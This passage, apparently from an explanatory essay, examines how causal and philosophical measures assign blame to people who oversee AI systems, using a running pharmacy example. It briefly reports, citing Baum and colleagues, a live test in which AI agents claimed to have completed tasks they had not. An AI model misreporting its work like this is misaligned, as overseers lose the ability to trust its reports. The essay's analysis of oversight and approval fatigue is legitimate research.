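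However, the score depends on the units used for payoffs. An action that is worse than another by 1 point scores 0.37. If the investigator counts the same payoffs in tenths of a point, the difference becomes 10 and the score drops to 0.00005.

A bigger problem is that an overseer can get a perfect result on both measures by not doing her job. Suppose a pharmacist checks a marked draft carefully, finds nothing wrong and approves it. The mark alone implies a 30% chance of an error, her clean check alone implies 0.3%, and together they imply 11%. Her share of the information is 47%. A colleague who approves a marked draft without looking has added no information, so her share is 0. Her approval also counts as fully reasonable because, using the payoffs from Douer and Meyer's example, approving the draft has an expected payoff of 1 and rejecting it −4.

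The pharmacist's real mistake was failing to check, and the calculation left out the option of checking. Including it gives a better answer. A careful check would have had an expected payoff of 7.3 before counting the effort, so approving without one scores close to 0 unless checking is very burdensome. But the investigator then has to put a number on the pharmacist's effort, as with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness.

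## What happens when the measures are applied to human-AI systems?

Computer scientists have tested causal measures of responsibility in simulations of X-ray diagnosis, intensive care and a factory with many robots. No person oversaw an AI in any of them. The simulations used a second neural network as the doctor, a fixed probability of overriding the AI as the clinician, and a programmed policy as the factory supervisor. The results show how the measures behave and what information they require, but they can't show whether the measures would assign responsibility fairly to a real overseer.

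### Passing uncertain X-rays to a second reader

In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) study systems in which an AI decides the easy cases and passes the uncertain ones to a person. They used a collection of 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. A simple neural network estimated the probability that each patient had pneumonia. If the estimate was very high or very low, the network's diagnosis was final. Otherwise, the image went to a stronger network, which represented a human doctor.

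The combined system made 158 errors. For each one, the researchers worked out whether the "human" would have made the same error when reading every image alone. They call the error inevitable if so, and avoidable if not. They then assign responsibility by a fixed rule:

| Kind of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, passed to the human | 2 | The human |
| Inevitable, not passed on | 83 | The AI and the designer of the hand-over rule |
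| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the hand-over rule |

The rule therefore assigns responsibility for 2 errors to the human and for 156 to the AI and the designer together. It does not divide the 156 between them.

These results do not depend on whether the human would have made the same error. A much simpler rule, which assigns responsibility to whichever side made the final decision, would have given the same 2 and 156. Holding the AI responsible for the 83 errors in the middle row is the hardest to justify, because passing those images to the human would have changed nothing. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin concede that this may seem counterintuitive, but reply that a responsible AI system should always consider whether a human could do better. They therefore judge the system by that standard and not by its actual effect on the outcome.

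This makes some sense as a judgment of the hand-over rule in general. The stronger network would have avoided 73 (47%) of the 156 errors the AI made in cases it didn't hand over, so the AI should have asked for help more often. But this doesn't show that the rule's designer contributed to the other 83 errors. A simpler reason to hold the AI's developer responsible for those is that the AI's diagnosis was wrong and a correct one would have prevented the error.

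The rule is stranger in how it treats the human, because it holds her responsible only for errors she would have made without the AI. Suppose a patient's chart gives the wrong weight, the AI marks its draft as uncertain, and the pharmacist approves it after a careful check. She would have made the same mistake by herself, so the rule holds her responsible. Now suppose the AI marks another draft as uncertain and she approves it without looking, although she would have written the correct dose herself. That error is avoidable, so the rule, read literally, assigns it to the AI and the designer, and she gets no blame for her carelessness.

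Qi, Schölkopf and Jin seem to assume that once a case reaches the human, she decides it exactly as she would have without the AI. That was true in their simulation, where none of the avoidable errors had reached the second network. But people often decide differently after seeing a machine's suggestion, because they can trust it too much. The paper's conclusion mentions that a human might be responsible for some avoidable errors, but the rule does not account for them.

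The human's total of 2 is also hard to interpret, because the paper does not report how many images the AI passed on. If it passed on only a few, the second network had little chance to make a mistake. In the pharmacy example, suppose the hospital let unmarked drafts take effect automatically and the pharmacist carefully checked the 200 marked ones. Of the 58 errors that reached patients, she would answer for the 18 she missed, and the AI and the designer for the other 40. If the system marked more drafts, she would answer for more of the errors, even though she checked each draft just as carefully.

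### Blame figures that don't match the definition

The paper also defines an overall degree of blameworthiness for the system. Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, it is a difference between two probabilities:

(chance of an error with the shared system) − (chance of an error if the human decides everything).

The score is the increase in the chance of harm, reduced if sharing the work saves time or money. It applies to the decision to use the system at all, so it belongs to the hospital rather than the overseer. This is useful because most of the other measures need a separate calculation to score the employer. In the pharmacy, letting unmarked drafts through would raise the chance of harm per draft from 0.0030 to 0.0058, so the hospital's score would be 0.0028 before any reduction for the 9,800 checks it saved.

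Qi, Schölkopf and Jin don't report this number for either of their examples. For the X-rays, they report that the system's F1 score fell from 0.896 to 0.831, and they treat that fall as the system's degree of blameworthiness. An F1 score combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases that the system finds, so a fall of 0.065 doesn't mean that the chance of an error rose by 0.065.

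Their error counts are not enough to work out the right figure. The shared system made 158 errors. The human alone would have made the 85 inevitable ones, plus some number x on images that the AI got right. With n test images, the difference in probability is therefore

(158 − 85 − x)/n = (73 − x)/n.

The paper gives neither x nor n. If there were 600 test images and x were 5, for example, the degree of blameworthiness would be 0.11, well above 0.065.

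The other example has the same problem. It uses essays by 13- and 14-year-olds on whether computers benefit society. Two people had graded each essay from 1 to 6. The researchers replaced one of them with the language model GPT-4, added its grade to the other person's, and compared the totals with the correct scores. Agreement was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They subtracted this from 1 and reported the result, 0.522, as the degree of blameworthiness.

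That figure measures disagreement, not the probability of error, and there is no separate result for two human graders to compare it with. The correct scores apparently came from the human graders, so human grading was correct by definition. The graders were real people, but they were not overseeing GPT-4, and the researchers did not divide responsibility for any particular grade. Neither reported figure includes the reduction for saved costs.

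### When later decisions depend on earlier ones

In the X-ray system, each image required one final decision, but many overseers make a series of decisions, each of which changes what the AI does next. Chockler and Halpern's method can give the wrong result in such cases, as *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows with an example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies.

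Under Halpern's later definition of a cause, the bodyguard's choice of where to put the antidote was a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the poison had stayed there. But if the antidote had been in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no real control over the outcome. The paper proposes a definition that rejects any explanation with more actions than necessary. Under this definition, the bodyguard's choice is not a cause, because the assassin's choice alone explains the death.

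A second problem affects people who would have repeated their mistake. Suppose a pharmacist approves a wrong draft in the morning. If she had rejected it, the system would have sent it again in the afternoon. If she would have approved it then, two of her decisions have to change before the patient is safe, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. If she would have caught the error in the afternoon, only one decision has to change, so it is 1. Her score is therefore lower if she would have made the mistake twice. The paper corrects this by not counting changes to a person's own later actions, which gives her a score of 1 in both cases.

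To see how much such corrections matter, the researchers simulated 250 card games between teams of software players and calculated how responsible each member of one team was for failing to win. When they corrected the definition of a cause, the largest total change in the two players' scores in any single game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. The calculations also required complete knowledge of how each player decided and of every chance event, which an investigator could have for a card-playing program but not for a human such as a pharmacist.

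### An AI and a clinician on a simulated ward

Another approach traces how the effect of an action reaches the outcome. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, consider a clinician who supervises an AI that recommends treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI recommends treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient does badly. Suppose the patient would probably have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E. This may be because E is a better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E and chosen something else. In the second case, C was not such a bad recommendation.

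To measure the part of the effect that passes through the clinician, the researchers first work out how she would have acted from then on if the AI had recommended E. They then consider a case in which she acts that way but the AI does what it really did. The difference between the outcome in that case and the actual outcome is the effect that passes through her.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, use this idea to break down the whole effect of an action. In their example, a simulated patient's treatment fails. At step 10 the clinician had followed the AI's advice to use mechanical ventilation. The researchers estimate what would have happened if she had given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure:

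| Treatment at step 10 | What the clinician and the AI do afterwards | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation | What they really did | 0 |
| Ventilation | What they would have done after vasopressors | 0.374 |
| Vasopressors | What they would have done after vasopressors | 0.82 |

The total effect is 0.82. Changes in what the clinician and the AI do later account for 0.374 of it (45.6%), and the treatment's effect on the patient's condition accounts for the other 0.446 (54.4%). The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the clinician's later decisions and the AI's, with the larger part going to the AI.

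This gives a way to adjust the clinician's blame. She might reasonably be expected to know how a drug affects a patient, but not how the AI would respond, especially if she had never worked with the current version. In that case, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest, she should get 73.5% of the blame for her decision. That would reduce the 0.82 to about 0.60. Their calculation assigns the remaining 26.5% to nobody.

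The adjustment improves on the simpler measures, which treat a consequence the clinician could predict the same as one that depended on the AI's next move. Its result still depends on a judgment about what she should have known. If she had worked with the same AI for a year, an investigator might expect her to predict its responses, and her share would return to 100%. The method also adds nothing in the pharmacy case, where nobody makes another decision after the pharmacist approves an order. It would be useful there if the AI were an agent that reacted to each rejection.

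For a broader test, Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 simulated cases in which treatment failed. In each round, the AI recommended one of eight treatments, and the clinician could override it. Treatment succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or left the hospital earlier. The researchers looked for changes to a single decision that would have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8, and found 8,728. The results don't cover changes that would have made only a moderate difference.

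The simulated clinician had a setting for how much she trusted the AI, which determined how often she overrode it. As trust rose, less of the effect passed through her later decisions and more through the AI's. With complete trust, her part was zero. This result, which the researchers call intuitive, follows almost directly from how they built the simulation, since a clinician who never overrides the AI can't change anything by responding differently. As with Douer and Meyer's information share, a zero doesn't mean she deserves no blame, since she was free to object.

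A smaller experiment had a similar result. In it, a language model directed two software agents as they picked up and delivered objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions. But the method gave the model a zero share of the responsibility, because the model could affect the world only through the agents. In a hospital, this method would favor managers, who mostly act through other people.

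The estimates also rest on an assumption that can't be tested with data. Several causal models can fit the same records but imply different outcomes had someone acted differently, so Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a particular kind of model to get a single answer. Their estimates were close to the true effects in the delivery experiment, but they could not calculate the true effects on the simulated ward. They repeated the analysis with different random numbers and with five other versions of the assumption, and the general pattern stayed the same. This gives some support to the pattern, but it doesn't confirm a figure as exact as 73.5% for one clinician.

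### Adding a list of duties

*AUDITA* describes a system that, unlike these methods, considers whether anyone broke a rule. It combines Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility with a duty standard, a list written in advance of what each party had to do. The system is for teams of AI agents and robots, which may include human supervisors. Its verdict on each party follows the law of negligence and has four parts: which duties applied, whether the party breached them, how responsible the party was for the outcome, and how serious the harm was. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and its degree of responsibility is above 0.

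The duty list also determines which omissions can be causes. In one of the paper's scenarios, a sensor detects a person entering an area where a robot is moving. The supervisor has a duty to order a halt within a certain time but doesn't, and the robot comes dangerously close to the person. The causal model has a separate variable for the missing halt order because giving that order was someone's duty. Both the order that set the robot moving and the missing halt order have a degree of responsibility of 1, but only the supervisor is culpable, since whoever ordered the robot to move had followed the rules.

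It is sensible to give a monitor's inaction its own variable only if the monitor had a duty to act. Without some restriction, everybody who could have stopped the robot would be a cause of the accident, including bystanders. But if nobody had a duty to watch the robot, the model would also leave out the company's failure to appoint a supervisor.

Audita reports a cause only if rerunning the events without it lowers the risk of harm by some minimum amount. This check is exact if every part of the system can be rerun in the same way. With AI models that may answer differently each time, it is a statistical estimate from many runs.

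The researchers first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner divided up each problem, three solvers worked on it, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers deliberately introduced some of the faults. When a team got an answer wrong, each method gave every member a responsibility score. The error in this table is the total difference between those scores and the correct ones:

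| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
| A language model reads the transcript and names a culprit | 0.589 |
| Each action is removed in turn to see if the outcome changes | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita without the duty list | 0.408 |
| Audita, knowing the right answer to the problem | 0.170 |
| Audita, not knowing the right answer | 0.159 |

Audita did slightly better without access to the right answer, because of how it treated honest mistakes. A solver can follow every rule and still get a problem wrong. The version with the answer counted this as a breach, while the version without it could judge only how the solver had worked. Overseers should prefer the second approach, since it would not blame a pharmacist merely because a draft she had checked properly turned out to be wrong.

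### Scoring a method by its own definition

These results are weaker than they look, because Audita and the "correct" scores both use Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, restricted to parties that breached a duty. The Shapley value ignores duties and produces shares that add up to a total, so it would have counted as wrong even if it divided the blame more fairly. With the smallest of the three language models tested, the Shapley value still came closer to the "correct" scores than Audita did, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111.

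The language-model judge had a different disadvantage, which was that it could name only one culprit. Even a judge that reasoned well could not have done well under that limit, because in 138 of 145 failures the correct scores assigned responsibility to both a solver and the aggregator. The solver had made the mistake, and the aggregator had a duty that, if performed, would have kept the mistake from affecting the outcome.

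The researchers also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents, and Audita's error on it was zero. They calculated the correct scores with separate code, which is a good way to catch programming mistakes, but both programs apply the same definition. The perfect score therefore shows that Audita applies that definition correctly, but not that the results are fair.

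Two of the benchmark's findings depend less on the definition. In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, the language-model judges always named a culprit, although the instructions offered "none" as an answer, while Audita never named one. In another 74 accidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered a halt. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs, unless the researchers listed the silent supervisor as a candidate. The overseer escaped blame because the log contained nothing she had done, which is almost the opposite of a moral crumple zone. This resembles Carro and Lagnado's finding that people divide responsibility among whoever a story mentions. Both results would be a concern for a hospital that asked a chatbot to find the culprit in its logs.

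The fairest comparison used 184 transcripts from an earlier benchmark, Who&When. One of Audita's two developers had also worked on that benchmark, but its labels name a single culprit and do not use Audita's definition. The recorded events could not be rerun, so the researchers tested a reduced version of Audita that only read the transcripts. It picked the labelled agent 41% of the time, and the three kinds of language-model judge did so between 41% and 51% of the time. Audita therefore had no advantage when it couldn't repeat the events and the right answers did not come from its own definition. The labels may partly explain this result. In 59% of the transcripts, an agent whose role was to check or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error but was not the labelled culprit.

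One practical test avoids the problem of definitions. Using Audita's verdicts to choose a single repair to the simulated factory prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as choosing a repair at random. Random choice is easy to beat, but the result is at least evidence that the verdicts can help an operator decide what to fix.

### How much depends on the duty standard

The duty list is the main factor separating the guilty from the innocent. Removing it raised Audita's error on the mathematics problems from 0.170 to 0.408. Changing the duty standard while keeping the facts of each incident the same reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8% of cases but left the degrees of responsibility unchanged.

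The graded part of the method may be even less necessary for real accidents. To design CulpaBench, the researchers collected 42 public records on robot accidents, mostly from American safety agencies. Whenever several things had gone wrong, every one of them had been necessary for the accident. Chockler and Halpern's number is 1 for every cause in such accidents, so fractions like 1/2 would never have come up. The researchers still included accidents with more causes than necessary in the benchmark, because legal scholars and philosophers consider them difficult.

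The pharmacy shows how much power this gives to whoever writes the list. Take the pharmacist who carefully checks the marked drafts and only glances at the others. Over 10,000 drafts, 58 errors reach patients, and her approval has a degree of responsibility of 1 in every case. Her culpability depends on the standard:

| Duty standard | Harmful approvals in breach of duty | Harms that following the standard would have prevented |
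|---|---|---|
| Check marked drafts carefully | 0 | 0 |
| Check every draft carefully | 40 | 28 |
| Never approve a wrong draft | 58 | 58 |

*AUDITA* would rule out the last standard, which judges people by whether they were right rather than by what they did with the information they had. The hospital chooses between the other two. If it requires a careful check of every draft but provides only enough staff to check the marked ones, she will be in breach whenever an unmarked error gets through. *AUDITA* also judges each party by what a reasonable agent would have done, which could protect her, but someone has to write that standard down in advance too.

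In the second row, the paper's description of its test and its formal rule give different results for 12 of the 40 unmarked errors, which a careful check would also have missed. The paper describes the test as whether the breach made a difference to the outcome, and in those 12 cases it did not. But the formal rule requires only that a party breached some duty and that some action of that party was a cause. The overseer's approval was a cause in all 40 cases, so the formal rule makes her culpable in all of them. Before using the method, a hospital would need to decide whether she is culpable for harms that a proper check would not have prevented.

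Two of Audita's technical requirements are also hard to meet with human overseers. The researchers could rerun their simulated supervisor because it was a program. With a human supervisor, an investigator could test whether a halt would have prevented the accident, but could not rerun her shift to see whether she would have ordered one after a clearer alarm or a night's sleep. Audita also accounts only for influences that pass through its recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible. If a ward manager told pharmacists in the corridor to hurry up, the log would show only their approvals.

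## When is an overseer morally responsible for what she failed to stop?

A pharmacist who breaches a duty that nobody could have carried out has broken a rule, but she may not deserve blame. To blame her, philosophers usually also require that she knew or could have foreseen what might happen, and that she had enough control over what she did. Under a similar test from Devitt, soldiers who work with AI are blameworthy only if they understand the situation, can intervene and are making their own decision.

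### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed an influential account of control. They look at the process that produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask whether it responds to reasons. First, the person must recognize reasons in a pattern that an outsider could understand. Someone who thinks $1,000 is too much for a Super Bowl ticket, but has no such objection to $1,001, has not grasped the reason. Second, she must be able to act on reasons, but it is enough that in one possible situation she would have acted differently because she had good reason to.

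A pharmacist who approves drafts without looking passes this test easily, since she would stop if a colleague shouted that the dose was lethal.

In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) argues that a person can have the control moral responsibility requires without the power to change the result. He imagines a driver steering a car to the right, unaware that a fault would have sent it right whichever way he turned the wheel. The fault never comes into play, and Fischer says the driver has the required control because he guides the car. Porter and colleagues' control condition is stricter, requiring that the actor could in practice have chosen not to cause the outcome.

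Suppose a pharmacist knowingly approves a wrong draft that a colleague would otherwise have approved a minute later. Both accounts would hold her responsible, because she could have refused to be the cause and the colleague's approval never happened. But the degree of blameworthiness can fall to 0.

### Failing to act

Investigators often blame an overseer for not doing something, such as pressing a stop button. But everyone fails to do countless things at every moment. In *Omissions*, a review of a 2014 book by the philosopher Randolph Clarke, Nelkin and Rickless explain his view that a failure to act is an omission only if some norm, standard or ideal called for the act. Audita's duty list works in much the same way.

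A duty to prevent harm does not make an overseer responsible for it if she had no real opportunity to prevent it. In one of Fischer's cases, John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks in the water would have eaten him on the way. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child.

Fischer contrasts this with a case of Clarke's. Sam promises to babysit and forgets. A scientist who was monitoring his thoughts would have stopped him from remembering, but never had to intervene. Sam could not have kept his promise either, yet he seems responsible for breaking it. Fischer explains the difference by asking what would have happened if each man had acted and everything else had stayed the same. Sam would have arrived, because the scientist did not in fact intervene, but the sharks would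 still have stopped John.

An overseer whose stop button is disconnected is in John's position. If she watches a robot head toward a worker and does not press the button, she is responsible for not trying to stop the robot but not for the injury.

Even a careful check would have missed 12 unmarked errors. If the pharmacist had a duty to check those drafts and had the time, she is to blame for not checking, but not for failing to catch the errors. Her approvals need a different defense, because approving is an act and she could have rejected the drafts. Her defense is that even a proper check would have given her no reason to reject them, so she does not meet the knowledge condition for responsibility.

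### Errors she never noticed

John made a decision, but most overseers who fail to stop an error don't notice it. Skeptics argue that hardly anyone deserves blame for this kind of lapse, because people are blameworthy for what they do in ignorance only if they are blameworthy for being ignorant, and they rarely are.

Clarke disagrees. He thinks a person can be to blame for a lapse if her lack of awareness falls below a standard that suits her abilities and situation. In his example, he promises his wife that he will buy milk on the way home, then gets distracted and drives past the store. By this test, one missed error is very weak evidence that an overseer is to blame, because a pharmacist who checks every draft carefully still misses some errors while working as well as she normally does.

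Clarke suggests that a person's past success helps set the standard. Nelkin and Rickless object that someone with a good memory who has seldom used it would then face a standard so low that she could hardly fall below it. The same would be true of a pharmacist who had always skimmed. The standard should therefore depend on what a person is capable of, not on what she usually does.

*Moral Responsibility for Unwitting Omissions* proposes that a person can be responsible for a lapse if she had an earlier opportunity to avoid it and was generally aware that such a lapse might happen, even if she made no bad decision at that earlier point. This view suits oversight well. For example, a pharmacist who knows that her attention fades after two hours has such an opportunity if she is free to take a break, but may not if the hospital allows no breaks.

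### Why blame comes in degrees

So far these conditions only separate people who are responsible from people who are not. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to explain why some people are more responsible than others. In their example, two friends each promise to pick you up at the airport and don't come. Marcia has been depressed and had trouble getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch one of his favorite movies.

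Thomas and Marcia both meet the minimum for responsibility, since either would have left home to claim a million dollars or escape a fire. But a slightly less lazy mood or a different movie would have got Thomas to the airport, while Marcia would have needed something drastic. Coates and Swenson hold that the smaller the change needed for someone to do the right thing, the more responsible she is for not doing it. People also differ in their ability to recognize reasons, which is why Coates and Swenson consider a 14-year-old who robs a store less responsible than a 37-year-old who does the same.

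Like Chockler and Halpern's number, this measure is a distance from what really happened, but to the nearest situation in which the person acts better. A pharmacist who would have checked a draft if the queue had been slightly shorter resembles Thomas. After six hours of approving drafts, she may be more like Marcia.

But a pharmacist who no longer cares about patients might also need a drastic change before she checked anything. Coates and Swenson face a similar objection about bigots, who can be blind to the reasons for treating people equally and still seem very blameworthy. They accept that something besides a person's current ability to recognize reasons must matter. For an overseer, the obvious candidate is how she became so unresponsive to reasons, particularly whether the job wore her down.

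Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, agrees that difficulty matters and adds the sacrifice the right action would have required. But she argues that even a very fine-grained measure of responsiveness to reasons can't fully capture difficulty. Hartford (2022) gives difficulty a smaller role, arguing that effort, skill and sacrifice reduce blame only to the extent that they make it harder to conclude that the person cared too little.

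Suppose two pharmacists each skip a three-minute check, one because forty patients are waiting for medicine and the other because she wants to leave early. If an investigator measures the burden of checking only by the time it takes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula treats them alike. Hartford's view separates them because only the second pharmacist's reason suggests a lack of concern. The formula could also separate them if the investigator added the patients' delay to the burden of checking.

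Knowledge more obviously comes in degrees, since a pharmacist can have more or less reason to suspect a draft is wrong. The degree of blame already accounts for this.

### Do overseers of current AI meet the conditions?

Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that the same thing happens to people who oversee AI agents. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool choices faster than anyone can review them. After enough permission requests, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

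High volume can remove an overseer's opportunity to stop errors, as in the pharmacy example. Suppose 800 drafts arrive in an eight-hour shift and a careful check takes three minutes. The pharmacist can check at most 160 drafts, which covers all 16 marked ones and 144 of the other 784. On an average shift, 8 drafts are wrong. If she spends every minute checking, she catches 3.8 of them and 4.2 reach patients. She would still have missed 2.4 if she had carefully checked every draft, so the lack of time accounts for the other 1.8. If she checks only the marked drafts, she lets through only about 0.4 more errors per shift than if she had checked drafts for the whole shift.

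Even a pharmacist who had time to check every unmarked draft would find only one error in every 350. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare, and harder if the system is usually right.

People also rely on AI too much even when they are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experienced programmers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Many of the clinicians' errors in reading knee scans came from trusting the AI too much.

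Overseers may have poor information too. Baum and colleagues cite a live test in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. An overseer who believes such a report may be careless, but she is less to blame than someone who ignores an accurate warning.

The evidence on skill loss is more preliminary. Studies of people who use AI for long periods have found weaker critical thinking and less ability to spot abnormalities. People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the skills they need to oversee it. Early evidence also suggests that people who write essays with a language model have lower brain connectivity, but this does not show that a pharmacist will miss a wrong dose.

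Even so, a particular overseer may have been able to do better. Over-reliance is not inevitable, since Douer and Meyer's student inspectors trusted a good system too little. General findings about fatigue do little to excuse Uber's safety driver if she was streaming a television show.

The research can count against an overseer as well as for her. Once she knows that approvals become automatic after a few hours, she has the general awareness of risk that can make her responsible for a lapse, provided she can do something about it. But developers and employers control most of the remedies that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends. Developers can add pauses at important decisions and help users keep track of what the agent is doing. Employers can rotate staff, train them to recognize fatigue and give them practice without the AI. The research therefore weakens the excuses of an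 employer who does none of this more than it weakens the pharmacist's.

A pharmacist who has plenty of time to review a handful of marked drafts clearly meets the conditions for responsibility. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions all day may only just meet them, even though her approval plays the same causal role.

### Taking on the role

Some people think an overseer is responsible because she accepted the job, regardless of how much control she turned out to have. Many participants in the study of Robyn, the distracted driver, reasoned this way. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers a related idea, that certain people could take responsibility for harm an AI causes simply by declaring that they do. This idea is attractive because a patient would always know whom to hold responsible.

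However, accepting a duty doesn't give someone the means to perform it. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the support available and compatible with the person's other duties. A pharmacist who must check every draft and also keep the queue moving has a role that fails at least the last test. If she knew this when she took the job, she might be to blame for accepting it, but she may not have known or had much choice.

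Devitt calls people in this situation "cooked apples", meaning good people whose institutions put them in untenable positions. They differ from "bad apples", who harm civilians deliberately, and "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. What a cooked apple accepted when she took the role may still oblige her to explain what happened, but it doesn't settle whether she deserves blame.

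### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) apply the idea of guidance control to the whole system instead of the person at the end of it, and set two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the "tracing" condition, the system's behavior must be traceable to at least one human involved in its design or operation. Baum and colleagues explain that a system tracks a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different, and that the human to whom its behavior is traced must understand what the system can do.

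Later work on tracking separates immediate reasons from longer-term plans and values. A self-driving car might brake and yield perfectly but still take a quick route home when its driver wanted a safe one. A drafting system could follow every dosing rule but mark too few drafts as uncertain because someone had tuned it to avoid slowing pharmacists down. Putting a pharmacist at the end of the process would not bring that system under meaningful control.

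This is a good test of whether a hospital should use a system, but it helps much less with dividing blame when something goes wrong. Veluwenkamp, who has developed the account, points out that some reasons apply to everybody, so a system's responding to the reason not to poison patients doesn't show whose control it is under. Baum and colleagues answer that the reasons should be those attached to a particular person's role, and they accept that the account then covers only cases where there is such a person.

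Another weakness of the tracing condition is that it requires only one human, so a hospital could try to meet it by training a single pharmacist to understand the system extremely well. She would then satisfy the knowledge condition better than anyone else and might take more of the blame, even though she would have no more time to check.

### Too much responsibility instead of too little

Matthias and Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm machines cause. In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Maximilian Kiener argues instead for an abundance of responsibility, with many people responsible for the same harm. He grants that the best AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand.

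The argument that Kiener and his co-authors develop in Baum and colleagues' paper depends on separating answerability from blame. A person is answerable if others can demand that she justify what she did. She might show that she did nothing wrong, or admit a fault but show that blaming her for it would be unfair. She is open to blame only if she can do neither.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that if a harm was unforeseeable, the person had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, so she has nothing to answer for. Kiener replies that she is answerable if she had an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm. Several people can have had such a chance, and each can be fully answerable. Baum and colleagues, like Zimmerman, hold that responsibility is "not a pie" to be divided among people.

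Others reject the gap for different reasons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that autonomous AI creates one. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) locates the problem in how people think about responsibility, not in the technology. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that it is either the old problem of assigning responsibility when many people contribute or the question of whether groups can be responsible agents. The pharmacy case seems to be the first kind, since the developer, the hospital and the pharmacist all made choices that affected the harm.

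Matthias and Sparrow could reply that many people may owe an explanation even though nobody deserves blame. Suppose the developer tested the system properly, the hospital staffed the pharmacy well and the pharmacist checked the draft carefully. The patient's family would get three good explanations and have nobody to blame. I don't think this is a serious failing, because sometimes nobody did anything wrong. But it means that having many people answerable doesn't fill the gap that worried Sparrow, who asked whom we could fairly punish.

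The argument also depends on who had the earlier opportunity. The hospital had ample opportunity, while a pharmacist who started last week had almost none.

### Oversight before the event

Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer write and revise an agent's rules, which moves most of her duty to before the agent acts. If she does this well and harm occurs anyway, she owes an explanation but does not deserve blame. She may deserve blame if she wrote careless rules or never read the logs. If the rules were good and the agent failed to follow them, the provider has to answer for the failure.

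In one example, an AI agent handles a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal is reasonable, but over a week most of them go to students who want supervision. She could have approved every refusal without seeing the problem, but reviewing the whole week would have revealed it. It is fairer to judge her by whether she reviewed the week than by any one refusal.

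But unlike most employees, the research leader writes her own rules. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that employers and regulators limit what an overseer can write, and they restrict their account of responsibility to one person supervising her own agents. In the pharmacy, the description fits the pharmacist less well than a manager who decides how many drafts the system marks and how many pharmacists are on duty.

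They also acknowledge that rules and inspections can become a ritual that only looks like control. Hindsight is another difficulty, because a gap in the rules will seem careless once it has led to harm. Baum and colleagues reply that the overseer must explain herself whatever the outcome, and that an honest failure to anticipate a problem can excuse her. But the people judging her explanation will know about the harm and may find it hard to ignore.

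### What a fair measure must respond to

Based on these arguments, one could test a measure of blame by changing one morally relevant fact about a pharmacist who approved a wrong draft without checking it and seeing whether her score changes.

| What changes | She deserves less blame if | She deserves more blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The hospital never told her how often marked drafts are wrong | She had the figures and ignored them |
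| Opportunity | She had too little time for a check that would have caught the error | She had enough time for it |
| Cost of acting | A check would have delayed urgent medicine for others | A check would have delayed her lunch |
| Who designed her position | She was exhausted after a double shift the hospital had ordered | She was exhausted after choosing to stay out all night |

A measure also has to combine these facts sensibly. If an overseer had no opportunity to prevent the harm, her blame for it should be 0, whatever the other facts are. A measure that added up points for each fact would give her a high score if she knew about the danger and would have sacrificed nothing by acting, even if her stop button was disconnected. She could still be to blame for not trying, so the measure needs a separate score for that.

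To apply the last row of the table, the investigator has to look at decisions made well before the accident. Fairness requires lowering the exhausted pharmacist's score, but it also requires assessing the hospital's choice to order the double shift. The investigator has to ask the same questions about that choice: what the hospital knew about fatigue, whether it could have found another pharmacist, and what that would have cost.

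## Who answers for the AI's share?

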